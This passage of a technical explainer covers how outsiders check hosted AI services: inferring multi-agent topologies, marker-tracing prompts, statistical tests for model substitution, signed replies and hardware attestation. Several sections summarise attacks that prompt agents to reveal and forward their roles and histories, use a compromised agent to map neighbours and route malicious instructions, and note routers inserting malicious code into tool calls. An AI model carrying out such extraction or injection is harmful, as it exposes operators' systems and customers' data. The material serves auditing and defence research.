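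Requesty put the number of agents at one to three. WaveSpeedAI's *Fugu vs Fugu Ultra*, a post by another vendor, attributes the same range to Sakana AI's documentation, so Requesty may not have worked it out from its own tests. According to the technical report, a workflow can have up to five steps. Both numbers can be right, because one model may carry out several steps, but the token counts can't confirm either.

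#### Zero tokens and a worker's name

The faster Fugu showed zero orchestration tokens, which isn't enough to establish Requesty's conclusion that it did no orchestration. Fugu selects a worker from a hidden state without generating text, so its design would produce no orchestration output tokens. The selecting model must read the request, which could in principle count as orchestration input. But Sakana AI lists the orchestration fields only for Fugu-Ultra and Fugu Cyber, a security product, so the zero for plain Fugu may mean only that the company doesn't report the number. Requesty's conclusion is defensible if "orchestration" means using several workers on one input, since Fugu gives each input to a single worker.

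Requesty also identified Gemini as one of Fugu-Ultra's workers, based on a worker's description of itself. The conclusion is probably right, but the reason to believe it is Sakana AI's technical report, which lists Gemini 3.1 Pro in the pool on which the company trained Fugu-Ultra. The worker might have guessed its name, or repeated one from another worker's output if its access list included that output. Even a correct name would identify only the worker that wrote it, and other models could have handled the rest of the workflow.

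The probe also tested a version that customers no longer get by default. The name `fugu-ultra` now points to version 2.0, and Sakana AI says the current pool consists of open and specialised models and does not rely on individual proprietary ones. Customers can still request version 1.0 by name, which anyone repeating Requesty's test would need to do.

#### A better experiment

Sakana AI accepts temperature and random seed settings but ignores them, so a tester can't switch off random variation and has to repeat each query many times to see how much the counts vary. On Fugu-Ultra, a customer's limit on output tokens applies only to the final response, and the orchestrator keeps its own maximum. A tester could ask the same question a hundred times with a low limit and a hundred times with a high one. If the visible output shrank under the low limit while the orchestration count stayed the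 same, that would be evidence that the hidden work happens separately from the final answer.

Plain Fugu allows a more direct experiment, because customers can remove individual models from its pool. A tester can ask a fixed set of questions several times, remove one model, and ask them again. If the answers change more than they did between the earlier repetitions, Fugu was probably using that model for some of the questions. If they don't, Fugu may never have used the model, or may have replaced it with one that answers similarly. Customers can't run this test on Fugu-Ultra or Fugu Max, because their pools are fixed.

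### Recovering the connections between components

Researchers have tried to reconstruct a system's whole topology, and usually report the result as an *F1 score*. Precision, $P$, is the share of the links on the attacker's list that really exist. Recall, $R$, is the share of the real links that are on the list. The score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The ferry system has four links because the planner sends a subtask to each of its two workers and each worker sends back a report. An attacker who lists three of these links and one false link between the workers has a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.75.

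#### Using only the public interface

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack that requires the least access. The attacker can only send queries and read final outputs. The attacker asks about the agents' roles and connections, and prompts each agent to pass the answers along until they reach the final output. After several rounds, a language model merges the answers, resolves conflicts by majority, and fills obvious gaps with plausible guesses.

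The researchers built five topologies in each of three open frameworks, Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, with GPT-4o as the model. The combined score for agents and links averaged 0.94, ranging from 0.90 for a star in Magentic-One to 1.00 for a chain in LangManus. These results show that self-description can be accurate when agents have information about their roles and neighbours and no instructions to withhold it. Some of the accuracy may come from guessing, since a model could fill many gaps correctly using the ways developers usually arrange a planner, a browser and a coder.

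A commercial product such as Fugu-Ultra may be harder to map. Its planner may leave the attacker's question out of the subtasks, and its access lists limit what the last worker can repeat to the user.

Liang and colleagues wanted the topology to route malicious instructions towards agents with more privileges. Their proposed defence, T-Guard, blocked 94.8% of the spread of such attacks in a prototype test. T-Guard is not meant to hide a topology, and this figure doesn't measure how well it does so.

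#### Controlling one agent inside

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Web Weaver*, assume much more access. The attacker controls one agent in the system, knows which agents take part, and has labelled conversations from another system in which to study how agents write. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a program on the labelled conversations to recognise each agent from its messages.
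2. The controlled agent applies the program to its incoming messages and so identifies its direct neighbours.
3. The controlled agent tries to make its neighbours forward their histories and ask their own neighbours to do the same. If they refuse, a model trained on known topologies fills in the missing links.

| Test questions | Recognising the sender (F1) | Topology, with forwarded histories (F1) | Topology, with links filled in by a model (F1) |
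|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Factual statements | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Statements about stereotypes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With forwarded histories, every link the attack identified was real, but on the common-sense questions it missed about 23% of the real links. The model that fills in links ignores their direction, so it can't distinguish a planner that instructs a worker from a worker that reports to a planner.

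A simple defence blocks any request that mentions agents' identifiers. It almost completely stopped an older attack that asked for the identifiers directly, but had little effect on Web Weaver, which relies on writing style. The researchers also had the other agents screen messages with Llama Guard, a safety model. A fixed version of the request for histories then scored between 0.56 and 0.69, while one that the attacker kept adjusting scored between 0.72 and 1.00.

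The tests used small open-weight models and no live systems, and the scaling experiment had 5 to 20 agents. The required access is realistic when several organisations each contribute an agent to a joint project, but a customer who sends requests to Fugu doesn't have it.

### Concealing the connections

Another attack, called CIA, relies on the fact that an agent's output tends to resemble the messages it has read. The attacker first induces the system to reveal the agents' intermediate outputs, then infers a link between two agents wherever one's output appears to depend on the other's. Two defences from 2026 respond to this attack.

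He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, propose a defence called MIRAGE. The agents work with their genuine topology, but the software rewrites any intermediate text that could reach an attacker so that it appears to come from a different, phantom topology. It adds signs of links that don't exist and paraphrases away signs of some that do. If $E$ is the set of real links and $E'$ the set of phantom ones, the difference between the two topologies is

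$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|}.$$

In the ferry system's dependency graph, both searches feed into the comparison. A phantom version might make the accident search feed the sailings search, which then feeds the comparison. The two graphs have three distinct links between them and differ in two, so $\rho$ is about 0.67. MIRAGE accepts only phantom graphs that differ from the real one by a minimum amount, contain no cycles and connect every agent to the final answer. According to He et al., MIRAGE substantially weakens topology inference and largely preserves performance on reasoning and coding tasks.

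MIRAGE fails if the attacker gets the original messages, for example from a leaked memory store. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this has already happened. Its defence sends fake messages between agents that have no real link, so that even the genuine record is misleading. The agents read these messages while they work, so the fakes must be convincing without changing the answer. *Illusion* chooses links whose messages have little effect on the receiving agent, adds them one at a time, and stops if the system's behaviour changes too much.

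The researchers tested two attacks on systems of agents based on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 3.5 9B. An attacker who suspects fake messages can also try to remove them first, so they tested two filters as well:

| Attack on the messages | No fake messages (F1) | Fake messages (F1) | Fake messages, language model as filter (F1) | Fake messages, similarity filter (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | over 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
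| GPT-5.4 reading the record | over 0.62 | under 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Filtering made the attacks less effective because the filters removed many genuine messages. But CIA still recovered a good part of the topology when it left the fake messages in, so *Illusion* makes the attacker's map unreliable but not useless. Three fake links added about 1,000 tokens per run.

The check on the system's behaviour is also relevant to what outsiders can learn, because versions of each system with different connections gave practically the same final answers. For each of 100 tasks per dataset, Cheung and colleagues ran the system ten times with fake messages and ten times without. They measured how similar the original system's answers were to each other and to the altered system's answers. In all 18 combinations of model, topology and dataset, any difference between these two similarities was within a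 margin they had set in advance. Accuracy passed a similar test in 16 of the 18. In the other two, both star topologies on graduate-level science questions, it fell by about two percentage points, which could be chance.

### Markers planted in prompts

A tester can try to find out where a prompt went instead of examining the answer. The tester puts a different random string in every prompt, records which endpoint received it, and watches for the strings in places where they should not appear. A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. There are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible strings of 16 characters from an alphabet of 16, so if a tester has used two million of them, the chance that an unrelated random string matches one is about one in nine trillion.

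In 2026, Dragos planted unique markers in about two million prompts and sent them through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many companies that host models. Novita, which hosts open-weight models, has admitted that it forwarded some requests for the Chinese developer MiniMax's models elsewhere. Such an admission is much stronger evidence than an unusual writing style or a slow response, because it damages the company's own reputation.

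A host can forward a request without substituting a different model. If it is short of capacity, it might pass requests to another host with the same weights. The customer would get the right model, but a company the customer had not chosen would receive the text. A host might also send a copy to an outside safety filter and answer with its own model. A marker that turns up elsewhere proves that the text reached another system, but the tester needs other evidence to determine which model replied.

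The absence of markers is harder to interpret, because a forwarded prompt may never appear anywhere the tester can look. Suppose a tester sends $n$ marked prompts to a host, and each forwarded prompt has a probability $d$ of turning up. If none does, the tester can be about 95% confident that the host forwards less than

$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

of its requests. If a tester spread two million prompts evenly over 100 combinations of host and model, each would get 20,000. With $d$ at 1%, the limit would be 1.5%, so a host could forward one request in a hundred and quite easily escape detection. The tester also has to guess $d$. A host that recognised the random strings as a test could handle those prompts correctly and forward only ordinary ones, so markers that look like normal text, such as invented ship names, would be safer.

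### Different designs with the same outputs

All these methods have a limit that more queries can't remove. Let $y$ be everything a customer receives in response to a request $x$, including the text, token counts, timing and any errors. Under a design $D$, each possible $y$ has a probability $P_D(y \mid x)$. An observation changes the odds between two designs by the factor

$$\frac{P_{D_1}(y \mid x)}{P_{D_2}(y \mid x)}.$$

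If both designs give every possible $y$ the same probability, even over a long conversation, this factor is always 1, and no number of queries will give a tester reason to favor one design over the other.

Such pairs of designs are easy to construct. Under the three conditions given in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, one model that acts out every role produces the same transcripts as a team of agents based on that model. The fake links in *Illusion* are an experimental approximation, though the extra tokens would show up on an itemised bill. But the provider's software reports the token counts and releases the text, so a provider could make the counts and response times match too, for example by reporting only one total or delaying the faster system's answers.

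A test can still make some explanations more likely than others. Suppose a tester initially considers three designs equally likely: one call to a model, one model in a loop with tools, and a planner with workers. The tester then sees a bill that is four times as probable under either the loop or the planner as under the single call. The probability of the single call falls from 33% to 11%, while the other two rise to 44% each. More bills of the same kind would almost rule out the single call but leave the loop and the planner equally likely. A tester who had not considered the loop would wrongly become almost certain that the system used a planner.

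A black-box test can reject a claimed design but can't confirm one. It can reject a claim only if the claim rules out something a customer could observe. The claim that a system "coordinates a pool of expert agents" rules out almost nothing, but a system that "answers every request with one call and no hidden text" should never produce a bill with 20,487 orchestration tokens. Because the provider counts those tokens itself, such a bill strictly shows only that either the description or the bill is false, though that may be enough for a customer deciding whether to trust the provider.

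Providers could make their claims easier to disprove by listing the model and token counts for each internal call. For Requesty's query, the orchestration input tokens would have to total 11,253, and the list could not include any model the provider had excluded from the pool. A dishonest provider could still invent a list with the right total.

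## Statistical tests of which model is answering

Testing whether an endpoint serves a particular model is easier than testing a claim about a whole design, because a tester can often get that model's output from a trusted source. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the trusted source, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the trusted model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the endpoint. The test assumes that $P = Q$ and raises an alarm if the replies would be improbable under that assumption. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when $P = Q$. The tester sets the maximum false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. *Power* is the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ, and it rises with the size of the difference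 and the number of replies. If there is no alarm, the distributions may be the same, or the test may have had too little power.

The tester also needs *reference access*, meaning some trusted way to sample from $P$. Four methods differ most in what they require here:

| Method | Trusted reference | Queries to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Replies from published weights, or from the same endpoint at an earlier date | 200–250 |
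| Rank test | A local copy of the model, including its token probabilities | 100 |
| Knowledge-boundary test | The developer's own endpoint | 105–681 short questions, up to ten per request |
| Summary watermark | The model itself during set-up, and a provider willing to run extra weights | One reasoning summary per decision |

### Comparing two samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a standard two-sample test:

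1. Choose 25 prompts. In the main experiments, each gave 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a continuation.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint.
3. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the endpoint returns only text.
4. Average these counts within the reference sample ($a_{PP}$), within the endpoint's sample ($a_{QQ}$) and across the two ($a_{PQ}$), and compute

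$$\hat D = a_{PP} + a_{QQ} - 2a_{PQ}.$$

5. Shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and recompute $\hat D$. Raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two endpoint replies at 14, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply at 10. Then $\hat D$ is $12 + 14 - 2 \times 10 = 6$. If all the replies came from one distribution, the three averages would be about equal and $\hat D$ close to zero. Statisticians call this measure the *maximum mean discrepancy*.

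The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantised (stored at lower precision) or watermarked. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but it detected swaps within the Llama family only about three times in four. It was also much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. At their 1% false-alarm rate, they would expect less than one false alarm on average. The test can't show why an endpoint differs, but some differences were large. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, whose co-founder Percy Liang co-wrote the paper, passed every test. The paper declares this conflict of interest. Together AI had disclosed that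 it used quantisation, so if the tested endpoints were quantised, the test missed a real change.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the same test to three unofficial resellers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from one reseller differed from the official versions on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a reseller provides the official model, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

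### One reply among a hundred

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the endpoint, because it samples repeatedly from a local copy of the model. This avoids sending the endpoint the same question ten times, which would be unusual for a customer.

For each token in a reply, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the test takes the natural logarithm of the actual token's rank. The reply's score is the average of these logarithms. A four-token reply with ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores about 0.52, and a reply with many improbable tokens scores higher.

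If the tester sorts nine local replies and one from the endpoint by score, and the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is equally likely to land in any of the ten places because all ten come from the same distribution. Over many prompts, its position, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, should therefore be spread evenly. This holds for any prompts and any distribution of scores, so the tester can pool results from unrelated questions.

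With $m$ local replies, the position for prompt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{\text{lower local scores}\} + U_i \cdot \#\{\text{equal local scores}\}\right),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A *Cramér–von Mises test* then sorts the $n$ positions and measures how far they are from even spacing:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}.$$

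Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest position, and $e_i$ is where it would fall if the spacing were perfectly even.

If the endpoint's model picks more tokens that the reference considers unlikely, the positions crowd towards 1 and $\omega^2$ grows.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations, with 100 local replies to each. They gave the two-sample test the same 100 calls to the endpoint, as ten prompts with ten replies each. The scores below are each test's power averaged over every substituted share from 0 to 100%:

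| Claimed model and its substitute | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit version | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit version | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit version | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit version | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit version | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The false-alarm rate was 5%, so a test that raised alarms at random would score 0.05. Neither method was much use for detecting 8-bit versions. The rank test did far better when the provider had added a hidden prompt meant to remove the model's safety behaviour, scoring between 0.858 and 0.895.

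The rank test's main limitation is that it requires a local copy of the model. Outsiders can't run GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on their own machines, so they can't use the test to check a reseller that claims to offer either.

### Answers at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for closed models that a tester can query only through the developer's endpoint. Models mostly agree on well-known facts, and a model asked about something very obscure may give a different answer each time. The test uses facts between these extremes, on which one model repeats the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often say something else. Wrong answers are useful because the test measures agreement with the reference answers, whether or not those are correct.

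The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the developer's endpoint to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and release dates.
2. Ask it each question several times under different settings, and keep only those with a stable answer. Optionally, drop questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
3. Ask all the remaining questions again and count how often the reference disagrees with its own stored answers. Calculate a 99% upper confidence bound on that rate, $p_0$.
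4. Put the questions to the suspect endpoint. If it gives $k$ different answers out of $n$, raise an alarm when a binomial distribution with error rate $p_0$ would produce $k$ or more less than 5% of the time.

One question for GPT-5.4 asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, with a stored answer of 126°C and a tolerance of three degrees. GPT-5.4's own answers were inconsistent on 1.6% of its 317 questions, or about five. The upper bound $p_0$ on this rate is about 4.1%, and an endpoint fails if at least 20 answers differ from the stored ones. Cheaper models usually exceed this limit by a wide margin. On the flagship models' question sets, the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano had mismatch rates of 72% to 79%.

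Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial models. The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier, and it rejected none of the 16 models when compared with itself. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions in which the substitute came from a more expensive tier. A stronger model can often recall the facts at the limit of what a weaker one can recall. A dishonest reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model, so these misses matter less than they might seem.

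Sixteen controls are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 16 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 17%. A later round with 28 models also produced none, and if the two rounds are treated as independent, the limit falls to about 6.6%. The calculation in step 4 assumes that the questions are independent, but up to ten of them share a request, so a fault in one request could cause several mismatches.

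Preparing the audit questions for six flagship models cost \$7.07 in total, and a check of GPT-6 Astra then cost about \$0.67. Fang and colleagues tested 42 endpoints on 11 resellers and flagged 12, while a 5% false-alarm rate would explain about two. Ten of the 12 were for Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. Seven resellers sold both models at a low and a higher price. The low-priced Opus failed at five of them, and the higher-priced Opus failed at one. Substituting models to save money would produce this pattern, but, as the paper says, establishing the cause needs separate evidence.

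### A hidden pattern in reasoning summaries

Some providers keep a model's reasoning private and show the user a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use only this summary for the check. The method is not a purely outside test, because the provider has to cooperate beforehand:

1. An auditor uses a secret key to assign each model its own set of words, covering about 30% of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between models.
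2. The auditor trains a small set of additional weights for each model that makes its summaries use words from its set more often.
3. The provider runs these weights whenever the model writes a summary, without receiving the key or the word lists.
4. The auditor counts the listed words in a published summary and compares the count with what is normal for the claimed model.

Suppose genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 55 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with only 35 is four standard deviations too low, so the auditor would conclude that the claimed model probably didn't write it. (These numbers are invented.)

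Zhang and colleagues tested four small open models, and a substitute model wrote half of the test summaries. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected on average 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. The lowest detection rate for any single pairing was 87.4%. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference, but heavier rewriting reduced average detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst forgery test, a substitute trained on genuine summaries passed as the claimed model 62.9% of the time.

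The check also covers only the summary. If one component writes the answer and another writes the summary, the claimed model could produce a perfect summary for an answer it didn't write. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to other safeguards to link the summary to the answer.

### When another model writes only some of the replies

A reseller could serve the genuine model most of the time but send, for example, 5% of requests to a cheaper one. A tester who could recognise every substituted reply with certainty would need only 59 replies for a more than 95% chance of finding one, since the probability that $n$ replies include none is $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$.

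Real tests sometimes flag a genuine reply as a substitute. With a 1% error rate per reply, as in the summary test, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 genuine replies. The tester therefore has to check whether there are more suspicious replies than the error rate would explain, which takes a larger sample.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduces a test called IRIS, which asks for random output and counts the replies that look unlike the claimed model's. This works because different models produce different patterns when asked for random output. Most other tests fix the number of queries beforehand, while IRIS measures how often a single reply reveals a substitute model and sets the number accordingly. In the configuration that Fang and colleagues ran, IRIS should mark an average of 5% of genuine replies as suspicious.

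The table gives the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of detecting substitution when 5% of replies are substituted. The second and third rows assume that the test marks every substituted reply and limits false alarms for the whole sample to 5%.

| What the tester can do | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Recognise every reply without error | 59 |
| Recognise substitutes, but also mark 1% of genuine replies | About 130 |
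| Recognise substitutes, but also mark 5% of genuine replies | About 340 |
| Only compare distributions, where 250 replies just suffice for full substitution | About 100,000 |

The last row follows from the formula for $\hat D$. If a share $q$ of replies comes from another model $A$, the endpoint's distribution is

$$Q = (1-q)P + qA, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q - P = q(A - P).$$

The difference between the distributions shrinks in proportion to $q$. The quantity that $\hat D$ estimates is a squared distance, so it shrinks in proportion to $q^2$. When $P = Q$, the random variation in $\hat D$ falls only as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of replies in each sample. An alarm requires the difference to stand out from this variation, so the sample has to grow roughly as

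$$N \propto \frac{1}{q^2}.$$

Detecting a provider that substitutes another model in 5% of replies takes a sample 400 times as large as detecting one that does so in every reply. Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia test cost \$0.14 on the most expensive endpoint, so 400 times as many replies would cost \$56. A regulator could afford that, but the provider would easily notice 100,000 requests to continue the same 25 paragraphs.

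The ordinary version of the knowledge-boundary test has a different problem, because its bound can be too loose to detect a substitute that answers only a small share of requests. Suppose a substitute disagrees with GPT-5.4 on half of the 317 questions and receives 5% of the requests. The overall mismatch rate then rises from 1.6% to about 4.0%, still under the bound of 4.1%. Asking more questions helps only if the tester also recalibrates the reference with a larger set, which lowers the bound.

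Fang and colleagues therefore use another procedure for partial substitution. They send each group of questions twice and check whether the endpoint produces more mismatches than the reference did. In simulations based on stored replies, the procedure reached 95% power once budget models answered 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes closer in quality had to answer 22% to 55%. The procedure would usually miss a reseller that substitutes one request in twenty.

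The same data can be used to estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute model. If full substitution would raise the mismatch rate by 40 percentage points and the observed rise is 6 points, the estimated share is $6/40$, or 15%. A tester who doesn't know which model is the substitute has to repeat the calculation for several candidates and report the range, which is useful only if the true substitute is among them.

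### Alarms without a substitution

A provider can change the distribution of replies without changing the model's weights. For example, it can change the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 69% and 31%. With enough replies, a two-sample test will detect this difference even though the weights are identical. A hidden instruction to answer briefly can change the distribution much more, while lower numerical precision usually changes it less.

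A missing space can be enough to make a statistical test reject a provider's model. Zhu and colleagues found that the two-sample test rejected Mistral 7B on one service in every trial, while their rank test rarely did. The service had dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. Once they restored the space, the two-sample test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

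Fang and colleagues compared several tests under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and inserted documents. Each test had 30 trials with the genuine model and 60 with a substitute:

| Test | False alarms (of 30) | Substitutions detected (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-boundary test | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| Two-sample test | 29 | 60 |

The knowledge-boundary test's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt the other methods, so an independent repetition would be useful. The count of 29 false alarms also depends partly on how a false alarm is defined. The two-sample test assumes that both sides use the same settings. If they don't, the test may correctly detect that the distributions differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models do. A tester who knows the endpoint's settings can avoid many such errors by using the same ones for the reference, but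 testers often don't know a reseller's hidden instructions.

A test that tolerates honest changes can miss changes that matter to some customers. The knowledge-boundary test accepted all nine endpoints that served GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2 at reduced precision. That result is right for someone checking whether the reseller switched models, but wrong for a customer who paid for full precision. A finer, question-by-question comparison did distinguish some of these endpoints from the reference. The tester has to decide beforehand which changes would break the provider's promises.

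A genuine model can still fail the knowledge-boundary test if an honest provider's system prompt changes its answers. When a system prompt asked for approximate answers, the genuine Kimi K2 gave a different number on 20% of questions and failed. Reference answers also go out of date. Six months after preparing the questions, Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints against their original answers, and GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An honest reseller of the current GLM-5 could well have failed a test based on the old answers.

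Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. A provider that recognises audit queries can answer them with the genuine model and treat ordinary customers differently. Fixed, published question lists are the easiest to recognise. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations, and Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions that a tester can keep private and rephrase. Both measures make audit queries harder to recognise, but neither method offers a guarantee if the provider still recognises them. The results apply to the requests the tester sent, and extending them to other customers requires assuming that the provider treated everyone alike.

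### Testing a system with several components

For a divided system, $P$ has to come from the whole system, including its planner, workers, instructions, memory store and harness. Nobody outside Sakana AI has a trusted copy of Fugu-Ultra, so a tester can't check whether a reseller's version, or Sakana AI's own, matches the published design. A known worker model can't serve as the reference either, because the system's answers would differ from the worker's even if Sakana AI ran exactly what it described.

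The tester can still compare the endpoint's replies with its own earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest for single models. A customer can save a few hundred replies today and repeat the prompts next month to find out whether the service has changed. If the test detects a change, the cause could be any component, a new hidden instruction, or a router that now sends more requests to one of its models. The cause may also be outside the system. If the ferry system searches the web for accidents, its answers will change after the next accident even though every component is the same. Prompts that need no search avoid this problem but leave much of the system untested.

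A system can also change without an alarm. Suppose a planner writes plan $z$ with probability $D(z \mid x)$, and a separate writer turns it into the final answer with probability $W(y \mid x, z)$. The customer receives answers with the distribution

$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_z D(z \mid x)\, W(y \mid x, z).$$

If the provider replaces the planner but keeps the writer, $D$ changes and $W$ doesn't. Define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. The old and new answer distributions can't be further apart than the old and new plan distributions, and they may be much closer. For a question about a boiling point, the writer probably gives the same answer whatever the plan, so $D$ has almost no effect on $Q$. The knowledge-boundary test would then find no change, even if the new planner did much worse on long research tasks.

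If the plan affects the answer in only one case in ten, the distance between the answers is at most a tenth of the distance between the plans. By the same reasoning as for partial substitution, a tester who sees only the final answers might need about 100 times as many replies as one who could compare the plans directly.

Fang and colleagues tested coding agents by putting their questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex. In all four combinations they tried, the answers matched the models' normal ones. The test is useful to a customer who wants to check the main model behind an agent without separate access to that model. But each agent answered within its own session, so the test doesn't show which models its subagents would use on a large programming job.

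A tester can narrow down the cause with several groups of prompts. In the ferry system, one group might ask for simple facts, another for a single search, and a third for a full comparison. If only the answers to the third group change, the component that writes simple answers is probably the same, and the cause is more likely to be the planning, the memory store or the way reports are combined. A change in the harness could produce the same pattern. To tell these explanations apart, the tester would have to run the test on each component's own input and output, which the provider would have to supply.

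## Proof that depends on the provider's cooperation

A provider that agrees to let others check its service can supply more evidence than each component's inputs and outputs. It can sign records, have its hardware report which software is running, prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, or let an auditor inspect its systems. In every case the customer still has to trust somebody, though not always the provider. The extra computing time ranges from almost none to hours per reply.

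### Labels and signatures

The easiest way for a provider to cooperate is to label each reply with the model's name, its version and the other components used. Anthropic's fallback notices are partial labels. Any company that handles the reply on its way to the customer can change or remove the label.

To add a *digital signature* to a record, the signer uses a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. A provider can still sign a record that gives a false model name, but the signature stops it from later denying that it made the claim. That could matter if a former employee or a leaked log contradicts the claim.

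Signatures are most useful against intermediaries. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports on a study of 28 paid and 400 free routing services. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code into tool calls. One service changed instructions only after 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it. A request can cross several such services, and nothing verifies that the tool call a customer receives is the one the model wrote.

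A signature from the model's developer would close this gap if it covered the reply, the model's name and a *hash* of the request. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text or file, and finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. A reseller that used a cheaper model couldn't produce the developer's signature for the reply. It couldn't reuse an old signature either, because the request hash wouldn't match. Signing takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model. But the customer still has to trust the developer about which model it ran.

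### Attestation

Attestation replaces the provider's word with a report from the hardware. It relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area in which a processor runs software that the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe an endpoint that combines a TEE on the main processor, which runs a *confidential virtual machine*, with one on an NVIDIA graphics chip. The check has four steps:

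1. *Measure the software.* As the machine starts, it adds each piece of software to a running hash. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th piece, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values, then

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big).$$

Changing any piece, or the order of the pieces, changes the final value. In Cai and colleagues' design, the measurement covers the operating system's core and a program that verifies the disk. The inference program then checks the hash of the model's weights.

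2. *Sign the measurement.* The chip signs the final value together with the public key of the program inside the TEE and a random number from the customer.
3. *Compare it.* The customer's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, and that the measurement matches a published value. Anyone who wants to know what that value stands for can build the public source code and see whether it gives the same hash.
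4. *Tie it to the reply.* The program signs hashes of the request and the reply with the key from step 2.

The inference program has to be public, but the weights can stay secret. If they do, customers learn only that a name always refers to the same weights, since they have no copy to hash.

Omitting part of this procedure can make the rest worthless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that if the attestation report contains no fresh random number, an attacker who compromises one session can present its attestation on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random value from each connection. Cure53 (2026) audited ExpressVPN's AI service, found that the signature check was missing, and rated the fault high severity.

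Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial version in which the customer's own software verifies the report and every reply comes with a signed receipt. But that software checks which version the provider is running only if the customer supplies a list of accepted hashes. Without a list, the customer learns only that some software is running on genuine hardware.

#### What it costs

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100:

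| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
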